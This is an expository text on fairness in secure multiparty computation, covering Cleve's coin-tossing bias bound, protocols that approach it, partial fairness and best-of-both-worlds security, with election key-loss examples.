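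In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) turned this idea into a proof that covers every protocol. Suppose two parties, A and B, toss a coin in r rounds, and in each round A sends a message and then B sends one. Both run efficient programs, and we can assume they draw all their random numbers at the start. If neither quits, their outputs agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Two independent fair coins would give ε = 0, and perfect agreement gives ε = 1/2.

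A party quits at round i if it sends nothing meaningful from round i onwards. The proof follows what each party would output if the other quit:

- aᵢ is the bit that A outputs if B quits at round i, for i from 1 to r. If B never quits, A outputs aᵣ₊₁.
- bᵢ is the bit that B outputs if A quits at round i + 1, for i from 0 to r − 1. If A never quits, B outputs bᵣ.

A can compute aᵢ before it sends its message in round i. It already has B's messages from the earlier rounds, so it can run its own program to the end as if no more were coming. B can likewise compute bᵢ after it receives A's message in round i and before it replies. The parties can therefore compute these bits in the order

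b₀ and a₁, then b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aᵣ, bᵣ, aᵣ₊₁.

Cleve defines 4r + 1 adversaries. The simplest one corrupts A and quits at round 1, so B outputs b₀. The bias is M − 1/2, where M is the larger of P(b₀ = 0) and P(b₀ = 1).

Each round i has four more adversaries. Two corrupt A, one aiming for B to output 0 and the other for B to output 1. Each plays honestly until round i and then computes aᵢ. If aᵢ is the bit it wants, it sends A's message for round i and then quits, so B outputs bᵢ. Otherwise, it quits without sending that message, and B outputs bᵢ₋₁. The other two corrupt B and do the same with bᵢ. If bᵢ is the bit they want, they send B's message for round i before quitting, and A outputs aᵢ₊₁. Otherwise, they quit without sending it, and A outputs aᵢ.

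The bias of each adversary is the probability that the honest party outputs the wanted bit, minus 1/2:

| Corrupted party | Wanted bit | Bias towards that bit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | P(aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 0) + P(aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ₋₁ = 0) − 1/2 |
| A | 1 | P(aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1) + P(aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ₋₁ = 1) − 1/2 |
| B | 0 | P(bᵢ = 0 and aᵢ₊₁ = 0) + P(bᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = 0) − 1/2 |
| B | 1 | P(bᵢ = 1 and aᵢ₊₁ = 1) + P(bᵢ = 0 and aᵢ = 1) − 1/2 |

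The proof adds these up. The two biases for a corrupted A come to

P(aᵢ = bᵢ) + P(aᵢ ≠ bᵢ₋₁) − 1 = P(aᵢ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁),

and the two for a corrupted B come to

P(aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ).

The term P(aᵢ = bᵢ) cancels, so the four biases for round i add up to

P(aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁).

The same cancellation happens between rounds. Round 1 contributes P(a₂ = b₁) − P(a₁ = b₀), round 2 contributes P(a₃ = b₂) − P(a₂ = b₁), and so on. Over all r rounds, only the two ends remain:

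P(aᵣ₊₁ = bᵣ) − P(a₁ = b₀).

The first of these terms is the probability that the parties agree when nobody quits, which is at least 1/2 + ε. In the second term, a₁ and b₀ are independent because the parties have not yet exchanged any messages. Therefore

P(a₁ = b₀) = P(a₁ = 0) × P(b₀ = 0) + P(a₁ = 1) × P(b₀ = 1).

This is a weighted average of P(b₀ = 0) and P(b₀ = 1), so it is at most M. The 4r biases therefore add up to at least 1/2 + ε − M. Adding the bias M − 1/2 of the adversary who quits at round 1 leaves a total of at least ε. The average over all 4r + 1 adversaries is then at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves a bias of

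ε/(4r + 1) or more.

If the parties always agree when nobody quits, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). For a protocol of 100 rounds this is 1/802, or about an eighth of a percentage point. The parties can lower the bound only by adding rounds, and they would need about 125,000 rounds to get it below one in a million. With an honest majority, they can reduce the chance of error by using longer numbers, without adding rounds.

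The bound is a minimum, and an attacker may achieve a much larger bias against a particular protocol. Cleve also described an r-round protocol whose bias is at most about 1/√r, and later protocols come closer to 1/r.

### The proof applied to Blum's toss

Blum's protocol has two rounds in Cleve's sense. In round 1, Alice commits and Bob replies. In round 2, Alice opens her commitment and Bob sends nothing. If one party quits early, the other tosses their own coin. The table shows what each party would output at each stage if the other quit then.

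| Stage | Alice would output | Bob would output | Probability that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | her own coin (a₁) | his own coin (b₀) | 1/2 |
| Alice has committed | her own coin (a₁) | his own coin (b₁) | 1/2 |
| Bob has replied | the joint result (a₂) | his own coin (b₁) | 1/2 |
| Alice has opened | the joint result (a₂) | the joint result (b₂) | 1 |

All the agreement comes in the last step. By Cleve's formula, the two adversaries who corrupt Alice in round 2 have biases that add up to

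P(a₂ = b₂) − P(a₂ = b₁) = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

An adversarial Alice can refuse to open when the result is 0, or refuse when it is 1. Both strategies give the same bias, 1/4, because zeros and ones are interchangeable here. Cleve's bound for two rounds is only 1/18, so Blum's protocol is far from the best possible.

The probability of agreement must rise from 1/2 to 1 over 2r steps, so the average rise per step is 1/(4r). The rise in each step equals the combined bias of two adversaries, so at least one of them must have at least half of it. A protocol with more rounds can make every rise smaller, but no finite number of rounds can make them all zero.

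The proof does not show that both parties can bias the result. In Blum's protocol, only the party who commits can bias it, so if one party is more trustworthy, that party should commit.

### From two parties to many

Cleve extended the result to n parties by reducing the problem to the two-party case. The reduction splits the parties into two halves, as equal as possible. Player A runs all the machines in one half and player B runs all the machines in the other, so only messages between the halves pass between A and B. This is a two-party coin toss, so one of the players can bias the other's output. In the real network, the members of a corrupted half can do the same. They privately pool what they know, work out what one of them would output if the other half went silent, and decide together when to quit.

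If n is even, n/2 colluders are therefore enough to bias the toss. For example, two of four companies can do so, even though they are not a majority. If n is odd, the two groups are unequal, and the proof does not establish which of them can cheat. Suppose five companies are split into groups of three and two. A protocol that could withstand any three colluders would also withstand any two, since a smaller group can do no more than a larger one. Neither group could then bias the toss, which contradicts the two-party theorem. So no protocol for five companies can withstand any three colluders, although the protocols for an honest majority can withstand any two.

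Cleve's bound for n parties is weaker than the one for two. In his model, the parties take turns within each round, and each sends a message on every channel to which it has access. With c channels, A and B may need up to r × n × c exchanges to imitate the whole run, so the bias is at least

ε/(4rnc + 1).

For five companies that always agree after 100 rounds on a single broadcast channel, this gives a bound of 1/4,002. If each pair has a private channel instead, there are ten channels and the bound falls to 1/40,002.

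These figures are lower because the proof counts every message as a separate exchange, not because extra parties or lines protect the toss. The parties speak in a fixed order, so we can put those who speak first in one half. A can then send all of that half's messages in one bundle and B can answer with another, so the imitation takes only r rounds. The two-party bound of 1/802 applies again. Beimel and colleagues accordingly give the limit for many parties as proportional to 1/r.

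The argument also works for groups of unequal size. However the parties are split into two groups, one group can bias the output of someone in the other. Suppose that companies 1 and 2 have the same owner, while companies 3, 4 and 5 rely on the same software supplier. No protocol can keep the toss fair whichever of the owner and the supplier is dishonest, because together they control all five companies. In general, a toss can be fair only if no two of the coalitions it must withstand together include every party.

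### What the attacker needs

The attacker in Cleve's proof runs the honest program, computes what it would output if the other side went silent, and stops sending messages at a chosen moment. Maji and Wang, in *Black-box use of One-way Functions is Useless for Optimal Fair Coin-Tossing*, describe it as a fail-stop adversary with limited computing power. Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs cannot stop it, because it never sends a false message. Private lines between honest parties do not help either, because the attack works without reading them.

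Stronger encryption would make no difference, because the attacker does not have to break any. Moran and colleagues point out that Cleve's bound holds under any computational assumption, since the attacker only has to simulate an honest party and decide whether to quit. The honest program must be able to find an output if the other party disappears, and the attacker can run the same program.

The theorem states only that one of the 4r + 1 adversaries succeeds. An attacker who knows the protocol can find out which one by running both parties' programs on its own computer many times and counting the results.

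Cleve's proof does depend on rushing. An adversary who corrupts B needs to see A's message for the round before deciding whether to reply.

The attacker must also be able to compute its own default output before its next message is due. Protocols can prevent this with delay functions, which take a known amount of time to compute even with many processors. If the parties must send their random bits within ten minutes, but computing the result from those bits takes an hour, an attacker has to decide whether to quit before it can know whether quitting helps. Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues (2024), in *Good things come to those who wait*, proved that any protocol that avoids Cleve's limit implies some weak form of delay function. Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions*, showed that delay functions are enough for a fair toss even when only one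 party is honest. The claim that no computational assumption helps therefore holds only if the attacker can finish this computation between messages.

The colluders also need a way to talk to one another in private. Cleve left open how much bias they could cause without one.

However, quitting is visible. The adversaries in the proof quit in every run, except for those that act in the last round, so a party that used one of them repeatedly would stand out. Cleve's theorem concerns only the honest party's output bit and ignores any penalty the quitter might face later.

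The theorem also counts bias toward an outcome the attacker does not want. In the divorce, Alice can always hand Bob the car by hanging up, which counts as the largest possible bias, 1/2. A weaker requirement is that nobody can gain by cheating, given what each party wants. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026), in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help*, note that protocols can sometimes meet this requirement without an honest majority if the adversary's computing power is limited. They prove that protocols whose security does not rest on such limits cannot meet it once half the parties may be corrupted. The one exception is a group of four in which all but one want the same outcome.

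### From coin tosses to other tasks

Cleve's theorem does not rule out privacy, correctness or security with abort. The attacker learns no secrets, because the parties in a coin toss have no inputs, and does not make anyone accept a result the protocol could not have produced.

The theorem also rules out fairness for many tasks that involve no randomness, because the parties could use them to toss a coin. Suppose two parties had a fair protocol for the exclusive-or of two private bits. Each could enter a random bit, and if either party was honest, the result would be random whatever the other entered. If one party quit, it would have learned nothing about the result, so the other could toss a coin alone without any bias. Cleve proved that such a fair coin toss is impossible, so a fair protocol for exclusive-or cannot exist.

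The same reasoning applies to the five companies' total. If they could compute a sum with full security against three colluders, they could each enter a random 0 or 1 and check whether the total was odd or even. A colluder could enter some other number, but the honest companies' random bits would still make odd and even equally likely. This would give the companies a fair coin toss, which is impossible without an honest majority, so no protocol can compute their total with that level of security. This holds even if the companies never want to toss a coin, because a protocol for sums has to work for every list of inputs, including random ones.

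This argument does not apply to functions that cannot serve as a coin toss. In a logical OR, for example, a party can force the result to be 1 by entering a 1, so the other party cannot make both results equally likely by choosing its input at random. *Full Characterization of Functions that Imply Fair Coin Tossing* (Asharov, Lindell and Rabin, 2013) identifies exactly which yes-or-no functions two parties could use to toss a fair coin, when each has a finite number of possible inputs. None of those functions has a fair protocol, but Cleve's theorem alone does not settle whether the others do.

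Some interesting functions can be computed fairly without an honest majority, although for about two decades researchers took Cleve's theorem to mean that none could. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) disproved that reading by giving fair two-party protocols for AND, OR and the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out whether the first is richer than the second without revealing their fortunes.

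The protocol for the millionaires' problem works when the list of possible fortunes is not too long. Number the fortunes from 1 to m, from poorest to richest. After a preparatory phase, the protocol runs through m steps, and each person learns who is richer in the step that matches their own fortune. In each step, the first person receives a message before the second does. If the first person quits at step k and the second has no answer yet, the second works out the answer as if the first had fortune k.

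Suppose the first person has fortune 3, learns the answer at step 3 and quits at step 5. If the second person's fortune is 4 or less, they already know the answer. If it is 5 or more, the second person compares it with 5 and correctly concludes that the first person is not richer. If the first person quits before step 3, they have not learned the answer. The first person therefore can never learn the answer and, by quitting, leave the second with a wrong one. The protocol handles a second person who quits in a similar way.

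## How small the unfairness can be made

Cleve's bound on the bias shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so two parties who exchange many messages may still get an almost fair toss. For more than twenty years, nobody knew how close to his bound they could come.

### Outvoting the quitter

The oldest method, which Cleve described alongside his theorem, is to repeat Blum's toss. Alice and Bob toss an odd number of coins one after another and take the majority. If Alice refuses to open a commitment, Bob tosses that coin and all the remaining ones himself. Alice can therefore replace one coin that she has seen and dislikes with a fresh one, which can change the result only if the other coins are evenly split.

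With 101 coins, the other 100 split evenly about 8% of the time. Even then, the fresh coin comes up the way Alice wants only half the time, so her bias is about 4 percentage points. Waiting for the tally to get close, when a single coin matters more, doesn't help her on average, because the chance that it never gets close cancels out the gain. The chance of an even split among r coins is about 0.8/√r, so the bias is of order 1/√r, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many coins.

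With more than two parties, each of the t colluders can quit once and replace one coin, which raises the bias to order t/√r. Beimel and colleagues later removed the factor t when the colluders make up a fixed fraction of the parties.

In 1993, Cleve and Impagliazzo gave a reason to think that two parties exchanging r messages could not reduce the unfairness below about 1/√r. Let Xᵢ be the probability that the result is 1, given the first i messages. It starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1, so its final variance is 1/4. Each Xᵢ is the average of the possible values of Xᵢ₊₁, so the steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to 1/4. With r steps, the average squared step is 1/(4r), and a typical step has size 1/(2√r).

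Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri (2021) explain in *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* how an attacker uses such a step. The party whose message is about to shift the odds can compute the shift before sending the message. The other party's backup bit, which it would output if the attacker quit, still reflects the old odds, so the attacker gains a bias of order 1/√r by quitting at that moment. If the backup bits don't follow the odds, the attacker can exploit that mismatch instead.

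The proof assumes an attacker who has unlimited computing power and follows the protocol except for quitting early. The attacker needs unlimited power because the early messages may contain commitments that already determine the result, and an attacker with limited power could not read them to compute Xᵢ. Moran and colleagues point out that commitments need no cryptography in this model. A party who never lies can choose a bit and announce "I am committed". The bound therefore also applies to Blum's protocol, the majority protocol and any other that treats commitments as sealed boxes and uses no other cryptographic tool.

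### Hiding the round that matters

Moran and colleagues got past 1/√r with a protocol that hides the moment at which the parties learn the result. In its simple version, it works as follows:

1. In a set-up phase, the parties jointly generate a secret round number i*, chosen at random from 1 to r, and a random bit c, which will be the result. Neither party sees them.
2. The set-up also generates two bits for each round, aᵢ for Alice and bᵢ for Bob. Before round i*, these are independent random bits, or dummies. From round i* onwards, they all equal c.
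3. The set-up splits each bit into two shares whose exclusive-or is the bit, and gives one share to each party. Tags on the shares expose any false one.
4. In round i, Bob sends Alice his share of aᵢ, and then Alice sends Bob her share of bᵢ.
5. If one party quits in round i, the other outputs its own bit from round i − 1. If there is no earlier bit, it tosses a coin alone.
6. If nobody quits, both output their bit from round r, which is c.

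Suppose there are six rounds, the secret round is the fourth, and c is 1. The parties might see these bits:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice wants a 0, she should quit in round 4, after she gets her bit but before Bob gets his. If she quits earlier, Bob outputs a dummy, which is a fair coin that Alice knows nothing about. If she quits later, Bob already has the result. But she can't tell that round 4 is the secret round, because her 1 in that round looks just like the dummies in rounds 2 and 3. A long run of equal bits would suggest that the secret round has passed, but by then Bob has the result too.

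Up to and including the secret round, Alice sees only random bits, whatever i* is. Her chance of quitting in exactly that round is therefore at most 1/r. Even if she does, Bob's dummy already equals c half the time, so her bias is at most

1/r × 1/2 = 1/(2r).

She can come very close to this by quitting at the first bit she dislikes. In a protocol of 100 rounds, she would then quit in about 99 runs out of 100 to gain half a percentage point.

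The set-up is a joint computation without an honest majority, so it can only be secure with abort. Alice may receive her shares and then stop Bob from getting his. This doesn't help her, because her shares alone are random bits independent of c and i*, and Bob then tosses his own coin. The protocol therefore produces an almost fair toss despite using an unfair set-up.

In the simple version, Alice always gets her bit first, so only she can cheat. A refinement halves her advantage by alternating who goes first. The set-up generates 2r pairs of bits and picks the secret position at random. Alice learns her bit first in odd-numbered pairs, and Bob learns his first in even-numbered ones. The parties put two shares in most messages, so they can exchange all the pairs in r + 1 rounds. A cheater gains only if they go first at the secret position, which happens half the time, so the bias is at most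 about 1/(4r). Drawing lots openly for who goes first would be less safe, because an adversary could wait for the draw and then corrupt the winner.

The table compares the three formulas, in percentage points. The figures for 1/√r show only the order of magnitude.

| Rounds | 1/√r (majority protocol) | 1/(4r) (secret round) | 1/(8r + 2) (Cleve's bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
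| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |

The secret-round protocol is within a factor of about two of the best possible, and Moran and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol or a better proof could close the gap. Their protocol needs about 250,000 rounds to reduce the bias to one in a million, which takes about seven hours at ten rounds a second. The majority protocol would need around a trillion rounds, or more than 3,000 years at that rate. The set-up adds further overhead, often large, because it relies on general methods for secure computation.

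### More than two parties

The secret-round protocol extends easily to an even number of parties when half of them may be corrupted. Suppose two of four companies may collude. In the construction by Beimel and colleagues, company 1 plays Alice and the other three jointly play Bob, with each of Bob's bits split so that any two of the three can recover it. If company 1 is corrupted, it has only one accomplice among the others, who can't read Bob's bits alone. If company 1 is honest, two colluders among the others can read Bob's bits but not Alice's. Either way, the colluders see only one side of the toss, and their bias is at most about 1/(2r).

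When the colluders outnumber the honest parties, the set-up has to deal bits to many subsets of the parties. Beimel and colleagues do this for any fixed number of parties, as long as fewer than two thirds are corrupted. For five companies with three colluders, the bias is about 8/r. If there are k more colluders than honest parties, the bound on the bias is of order 2^(2^(k+1))/r, so the numerator rises from 16 when k is 1 to 256 when k is 2 and 65,536 when k is 3.

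When the set-up fails between two parties, the honest one can toss a coin alone, but several honest parties still have to agree on a common bit. Beimel and colleagues therefore use a set-up that identifies at least one cheater to all the honest parties whenever it fails.

The method fails when two thirds of the parties may be corrupted. Haitner and Tsfadia (2017), in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol*, explain why with three parties, A, B and C, two of which may be corrupted. If C quits, A and B must finish with a two-party toss, which must itself be nearly fair because one of them may also be corrupted. Before every round, A and B must therefore hold shares of a complete two-party toss, with a long row of backup bits. These bits must be mixed before the secret round and must all equal the result from then on. If A and B are the two corrupted parties, they can pool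 their shares, read the whole row, recognise the secret round before C gets its bit, and quit. Their bias then stays constant however many rounds there are.

Haitner and Tsfadia avoid this by limiting how much any single round matters. They go back to a majority of many coins, whose odds shift gradually and in public. In each round, the parties first get backup bits drawn at random according to the new odds, then learn those odds. The backup bits reveal little about the latest shift, so a party that quits on seeing them gains little. The bias is of order (log r)³/r. They had first claimed (log r)²/r, but that proof was flawed.

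Alon and Omri combined the two approaches for any fixed number of parties, with fewer than three quarters corrupted. Buchbinder and colleagues, whose result Haitner and colleagues report, gave a protocol for n parties with a bias of order

n³ × 2ⁿ / r^(1/2 + 1/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2)).

The exponent of r is 1 for three parties, 2/3 for four and 4/7 for five. As the number of parties grows, it approaches 1/2, the exponent for the majority protocol.

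| Parties | Corrupted | Order of the bias for a fixed number of parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/r | Moran and colleagues |
| Any fixed number | Fewer than two thirds | 1/r | Beimel and colleagues |
| 3 | 2 | (log r)³/r | Haitner and Tsfadia |
| Any fixed number | Fewer than three quarters | (log r)³/r | Alon and Omri |
| 4 | 3 | 1/r^(2/3) | Buchbinder and colleagues |
| 5 | 4 | 1/r^(4/7) | Buchbinder and colleagues |

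These formulas describe what happens as r grows without limit, and the advantage over the majority protocol can take many rounds to appear. Ignoring constant factors and using natural logarithms, (log r)³/r falls below 1/√r only after more than 20 million rounds. For five companies with four colluders, Buchbinder and colleagues' formula is 4,000/r^(4/7) and the majority protocol's is 4/√r, so the first is smaller only beyond 10⁴² rounds. The plain majority of many coins is therefore still the practical choice when all but one of the five companies may be corrupt, although it is not a very good one.

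### What cryptography it takes

The majority protocol needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The secret-round protocol needs oblivious transfer for its setup. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one, without the sender learning which or the receiver learning the other.

Nobody has proved that oblivious transfer is necessary, but weaker tools seem not to be enough. Maji and Wang showed that a protocol has a bias of at least order 1/√r if it uses one-way functions or public-key encryption only as a black box, without relying on how they work inside. Haitner and colleagues dropped the black-box restriction but covered only protocols whose number of rounds r does not grow with the key length. They showed that such a protocol with a bias below 1/(25,600√r) would let two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that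 anyone can read, at least for infinitely many key lengths. One-way functions are not believed to be enough for that.

Recent work tries to avoid the trade-off between rounds and bias by changing the assumptions or the goal. Ball and colleagues changed the assumptions and built a fair toss from delay functions. Earlier protocols of this kind relied on assumptions that nobody knew how to satisfy without some idealised component. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, changed the goal and require only that no coalition has an incentive to deviate. Previous protocols for large coalitions assumed that each party wants exactly one outcome, while Zhang and Wu consider arbitrary preferences.

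### Almost fair computation of other functions

Jonathan Katz suggested a way to extend the idea of a small bias to tasks with inputs, and Gordon and Katz developed it. A protocol is 1/p-secure if it is hard to tell apart from a computation by the perfect accountant, who always delivers the result to everyone. For every adversary in the real run there must be one in the ideal process such that any efficient test D satisfies

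|P(D outputs 1 on REAL) − P(D outputs 1 on IDEAL)| ≤ 1/p,

apart from a negligible error. For a coin toss, this implies a bias of at most 1/p.

Security with abort compares a protocol with a weakened version of the trusted accountant and allows only a negligible difference, whereas 1/p-security compares it with the perfect accountant and allows a difference of about 1/p. Neither implies the other, as Moran and colleagues note. A protocol that revealed everyone's inputs in one run out of 100 could still be 1/100-secure, but it would not be secure with abort. Companies with sensitive data therefore need privacy as a separate guarantee, which Gordon and Katz's two-party protocols provide.

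Those protocols also use a secret round. In each round before it, each party receives a dummy value, which is the function computed on its own input and a random input in place of the other party's. An attacker who can guess the right answer may recognise it when it appears. But if the other party has only N possible inputs, each dummy value has at least a 1/N chance of being the right answer too, so the attacker can't be sure that the secret round has come. With r rounds, the security gap is of order N/r, where N is the smaller of the two parties' numbers of possible inputs. For two companies that each report a loss from 0 to 12 million dollars, in whole millions, N is 13, and about 1,300 rounds give a gap of order 1%. If both parties have too many possible inputs for this but the function has few possible results, a different choice of dummy values gives a gap of order (number of results)/√r.

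Even this weaker goal is impossible for some functions. Gordon and Katz's example is essentially a swap of two secrets. Each party inputs a long secret, a tag that authenticates it, and the key for checking the other party's tag. The function releases the secrets only if both tags are valid. A dummy value can't be mistaken for the other party's secret, because the chance of guessing that secret is negligible. Whoever gets the real secret first therefore recognises it and can quit at once. Assuming that very strong one-way functions exist, no protocol for this function is 1/p-secure for any p above 2.

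Beimel, Omri and Orlov (2018), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness*, extended the positive results to a fixed number of parties with fewer than two thirds corrupted. Their protocol for a function without randomness takes

r = p × d^(m × 2ᵗ)

rounds, where m is the number of parties, t the number of colluders and d the number of possible inputs per party. For five companies that each enter a single bit, with three colluders and p = 100, this comes to about 110 trillion rounds. The protocol is also not private, because the adversary can keep one corrupted party active after the others quit and so learn what the honest parties output. And if the number of parties may grow without limit, 1/p-security is impossible in general. For several parties, partial fairness is so far a theoretical possibility rather than something they could use.

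### Functions that need no compromise

Logical OR can be perfectly fair because a cheater could force a 1 even in the ideal process, where a trusted party computes the answer. Similarly, Cleve's theorem does not apply to the majority vote of three parties, because two colluders can force the result by entering the same bit. If a cheater quits and leaves the honest party with an answer that looks wrong, this does no more harm than the ideal process allows, as long as the cheater could have caused the same answer by choosing its input.

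Gordon, Hazay and colleagues showed that this can work even for a function that contains an exclusive-or:

| | Bob enters 1 | Bob enters 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice enters 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice enters 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice enters 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are an exclusive-or, which has no fair protocol by itself. The third row lets Alice force an output of 1. The protocol again has a secret round, but now each round has a 1/5 chance of being the secret one if it hasn't already occurred. Before the secret round, Alice's dummies use a random input for Bob, and Bob's use a random input for Alice. Bob's dummies are therefore 1 with probability 2/3, whatever his input.

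Suppose Alice and Bob both enter 1, so the right answer is 0, and Alice quits in the first round. She sees a 0 with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5, and Bob's backup bit is then 1 with probability 2/3. The chance that she sees a 0 and Bob outputs a 1 is 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5.

With the accountant, an adversary can produce exactly the same figures. With probability 1/5, it decides that the secret round has come and enters Alice's real input, and both parties get a 0. Otherwise it makes up a dummy for her, which is 0 half the time, and can still choose what to enter. After a dummy 0, it enters 2 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3. Bob gets a 1 either way, so the chance of a 0 for Alice and a 1 for Bob is 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, as in the real run. If Bob had entered 2, he would get a 1 with probability 2/3, which also matches. Without the third row, the adversary would always have to enter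 2, and a Bob who had entered 2 would never get a 1.

Alice therefore gains nothing by quitting that she couldn't have gotten from the accountant. The only remaining error is the chance that the secret round never comes, which falls exponentially with the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, it is (4/5)¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. In a coin toss, the adversary has no input to choose, so it cannot use one to reproduce the effect of quitting.

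In 2015, Asharov, Beimel and colleagues determined which yes-or-no functions two parties can compute fairly when both get the same answer and each has a finite number of inputs. The function can be written as a table of zeros and ones. A fair protocol exists exactly when some weighted sum of the rows, or of the columns, is all ones or all zeros. The weights must add up to 1 but may be negative. In the table above, the third row is enough on its own. For exclusive-or, weights w and 1 − w on the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) give (1 − w, w). These entries add up to 1, so they can't both be 1 or both be 0.

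## Why one protocol cannot give the best guarantee on both sides of the threshold

Some tasks, like computing the five companies' total, have no fair protocol without an honest majority. For such tasks, the designer has to choose between two kinds of protocol before knowing how many companies will cheat. A protocol for an honest majority delivers the total even if two malicious companies collude, but three colluding companies can read every figure. A protocol that is secure with abort reveals nothing beyond the total, however many companies collude, but a single company can stop it. Ishai, Katz and colleagues (2010) asked in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* whether one protocol could have both strengths.

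In an election run with an honest-majority protocol, a majority that colludes can learn how everyone else voted. A protocol that provides security with abort prevents colluders, however many there are, from learning anything about the other votes beyond what the tally reveals, but it lets any voter stop the count. If each voter independently has a 1% chance of dropping out, even by accident, an election with five voters fails to produce a result about 5% of the time. With a hundred voters it fails about 63% of the time, and with a thousand it almost always fails.

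In general, no protocol has both strengths. Let t be the number of malicious parties against which a protocol has full security, and s the number against which it has at least security with abort. Full security includes security with abort, so s is never smaller than t. If t is at least 1 and

t + s ≥ n,

there are functions that no protocol can compute with both guarantees. If t + s < n, every function has a protocol with both.

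### Secrets that have to last

The limit is easiest to see when the parties must keep a secret for later. Suppose the five companies jointly store a secret figure in January and want to open it in June. If t of them may disappear in the meantime, the other n − t must be able to open it without them. But those n − t companies could then also collude to open it in February. If the figure must stay secret from any s colluding companies, s must therefore be smaller than n − t, so t + s < n. The colluders only have to pool what they already hold, so the limit applies even if they are semi-honest.

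Cryptographers call a computation reactive if it takes inputs or gives outputs in several stages and keeps secret data between them. Examples include sealed bids that the parties open later and a running total that they update every quarter. In 2006, Ishai and colleagues proved that some reactive tasks have no protocol with both full security against t malicious parties and privacy against s semi-honest ones when t + s ≥ n.

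The International Association for Cryptologic Research faced this limit in its 2025 election. It had split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to take part, so that no two could collude to read votes or fix the outcome. One trustee lost his key, and nobody could decrypt the result. According to heise online's *WTF*, members had voted for a month to fill seven posts and had to vote again. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association would let any two of the three trustees decrypt the new results.

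The association went from t = 0 and s = 2 to t = 1 and s = 1, which are the only two choices for three trustees. The second vote could survive a lost key, but two colluding trustees could now decrypt the votes. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt, which would protect against two lost keys or two colluders.

Spare copies of a key help only if they can fail independently. In March 2026, officials in Basel needed two digital keys to open an electronic ballot box. They had stored each key on three USB sticks, but reading the sticks required another code, according to Swissinfo's *Que pensent les spécialistes du mystère de l'urne de vote électronique verrouillée*. The code had worked before the vote but then stopped working, so one of the two locks stayed shut and officials could not count the votes of more than 2,000 Swiss citizens living abroad.

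### Choosing between the two guarantees

The companies can reach the limit by adapting the method of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Before the computation starts, each company splits its input and its random choices into shares, any s + 1 of which recover them. The companies then run a protocol that is secure with abort, using zero-knowledge proofs to show that they followed each step correctly. If a company goes silent or fails a proof, the others recover its data from their shares and play its part. After t companies have dropped out, the n − t that remain have enough shares to finish, because n − t is at least s + 1. But s colluders have too few shares to recover an honest company's input.

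The table gives the largest possible s for each t.

| Full security against (t) | s with 5 parties | s with 7 parties | s with 9 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | – | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | – | – | 4 |

The row for t = 1 means that, with five companies, one cheating company can't block the total, falsify it or read another company's figure. Two or three colluders may be able to see the total and then keep it from the others, but they still can't read the others' figures or make them accept a wrong total. Against four colluders, the protocol guarantees nothing. With nine companies and the same t, the figures stay private and the total stays correct against up to seven colluders.

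Each additional party raises the sum of t and s by one. A sixth company can't raise t above two, but it can raise s from two to three if the companies require four shares for recovery.

### Starting again from the inputs

Many computations happen only once: each party enters one input and gets one result. If such a run fails, the parties still have their inputs and can start again with a different protocol, whereas in a reactive task the secret data from earlier stages would be lost. Ishai and colleagues use this in a protocol with two phases. For the five companies, it works as follows:

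1. The companies run a protocol that is secure with abort against any number of colluders. Instead of the total, it gives each company a share of the total, and any three shares recover it. The shares carry checks that expose false ones.
2. If the first phase succeeds, the companies exchange their shares and recover the total.
3. If someone breaks off the first phase, the companies start again from their original figures with an honest-majority protocol.

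This gives full security against any two malicious companies and against any four semi-honest ones. Semi-honest colluders never break off, so the run ends at step 2 and they learn only the total. Two malicious companies can force the others into step 3, but they learn nothing about the total from their two shares, and the honest-majority protocol is secure against two colluders. Without a broadcast channel or keys set up in advance, a variant works as long as fewer than a third of the parties are malicious.

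The first phase has to produce shares of the total because a company that saw the total itself could abort and enter a different figure in the second phase. It would then learn two totals and could choose its second figure based on the first total.

Three malicious colluders can defeat the protocol by breaking off the first phase and reading everyone's figures in the second. The other parties will notice, and Ishai and colleagues point out that real parties may have a lot to lose if others can identify them as responsible. Colluders who are unwilling to break off learn no more than semi-honest ones.

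### The second guess

In the same 2006 paper, Ishai and colleagues showed that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can also protect privacy against a malicious majority for every function.

The example amounts to a guessing game for three parties. C holds a secret digit (0, 1 or 2), A enters a guess, and B enters nothing. If the guess is right, B learns the digit; otherwise B learns only that it was wrong. If a trusted party ran the game, A and B would get only one guess between them, even if they colluded. If C picked the digit at random, they would learn it for certain only a third of the time.

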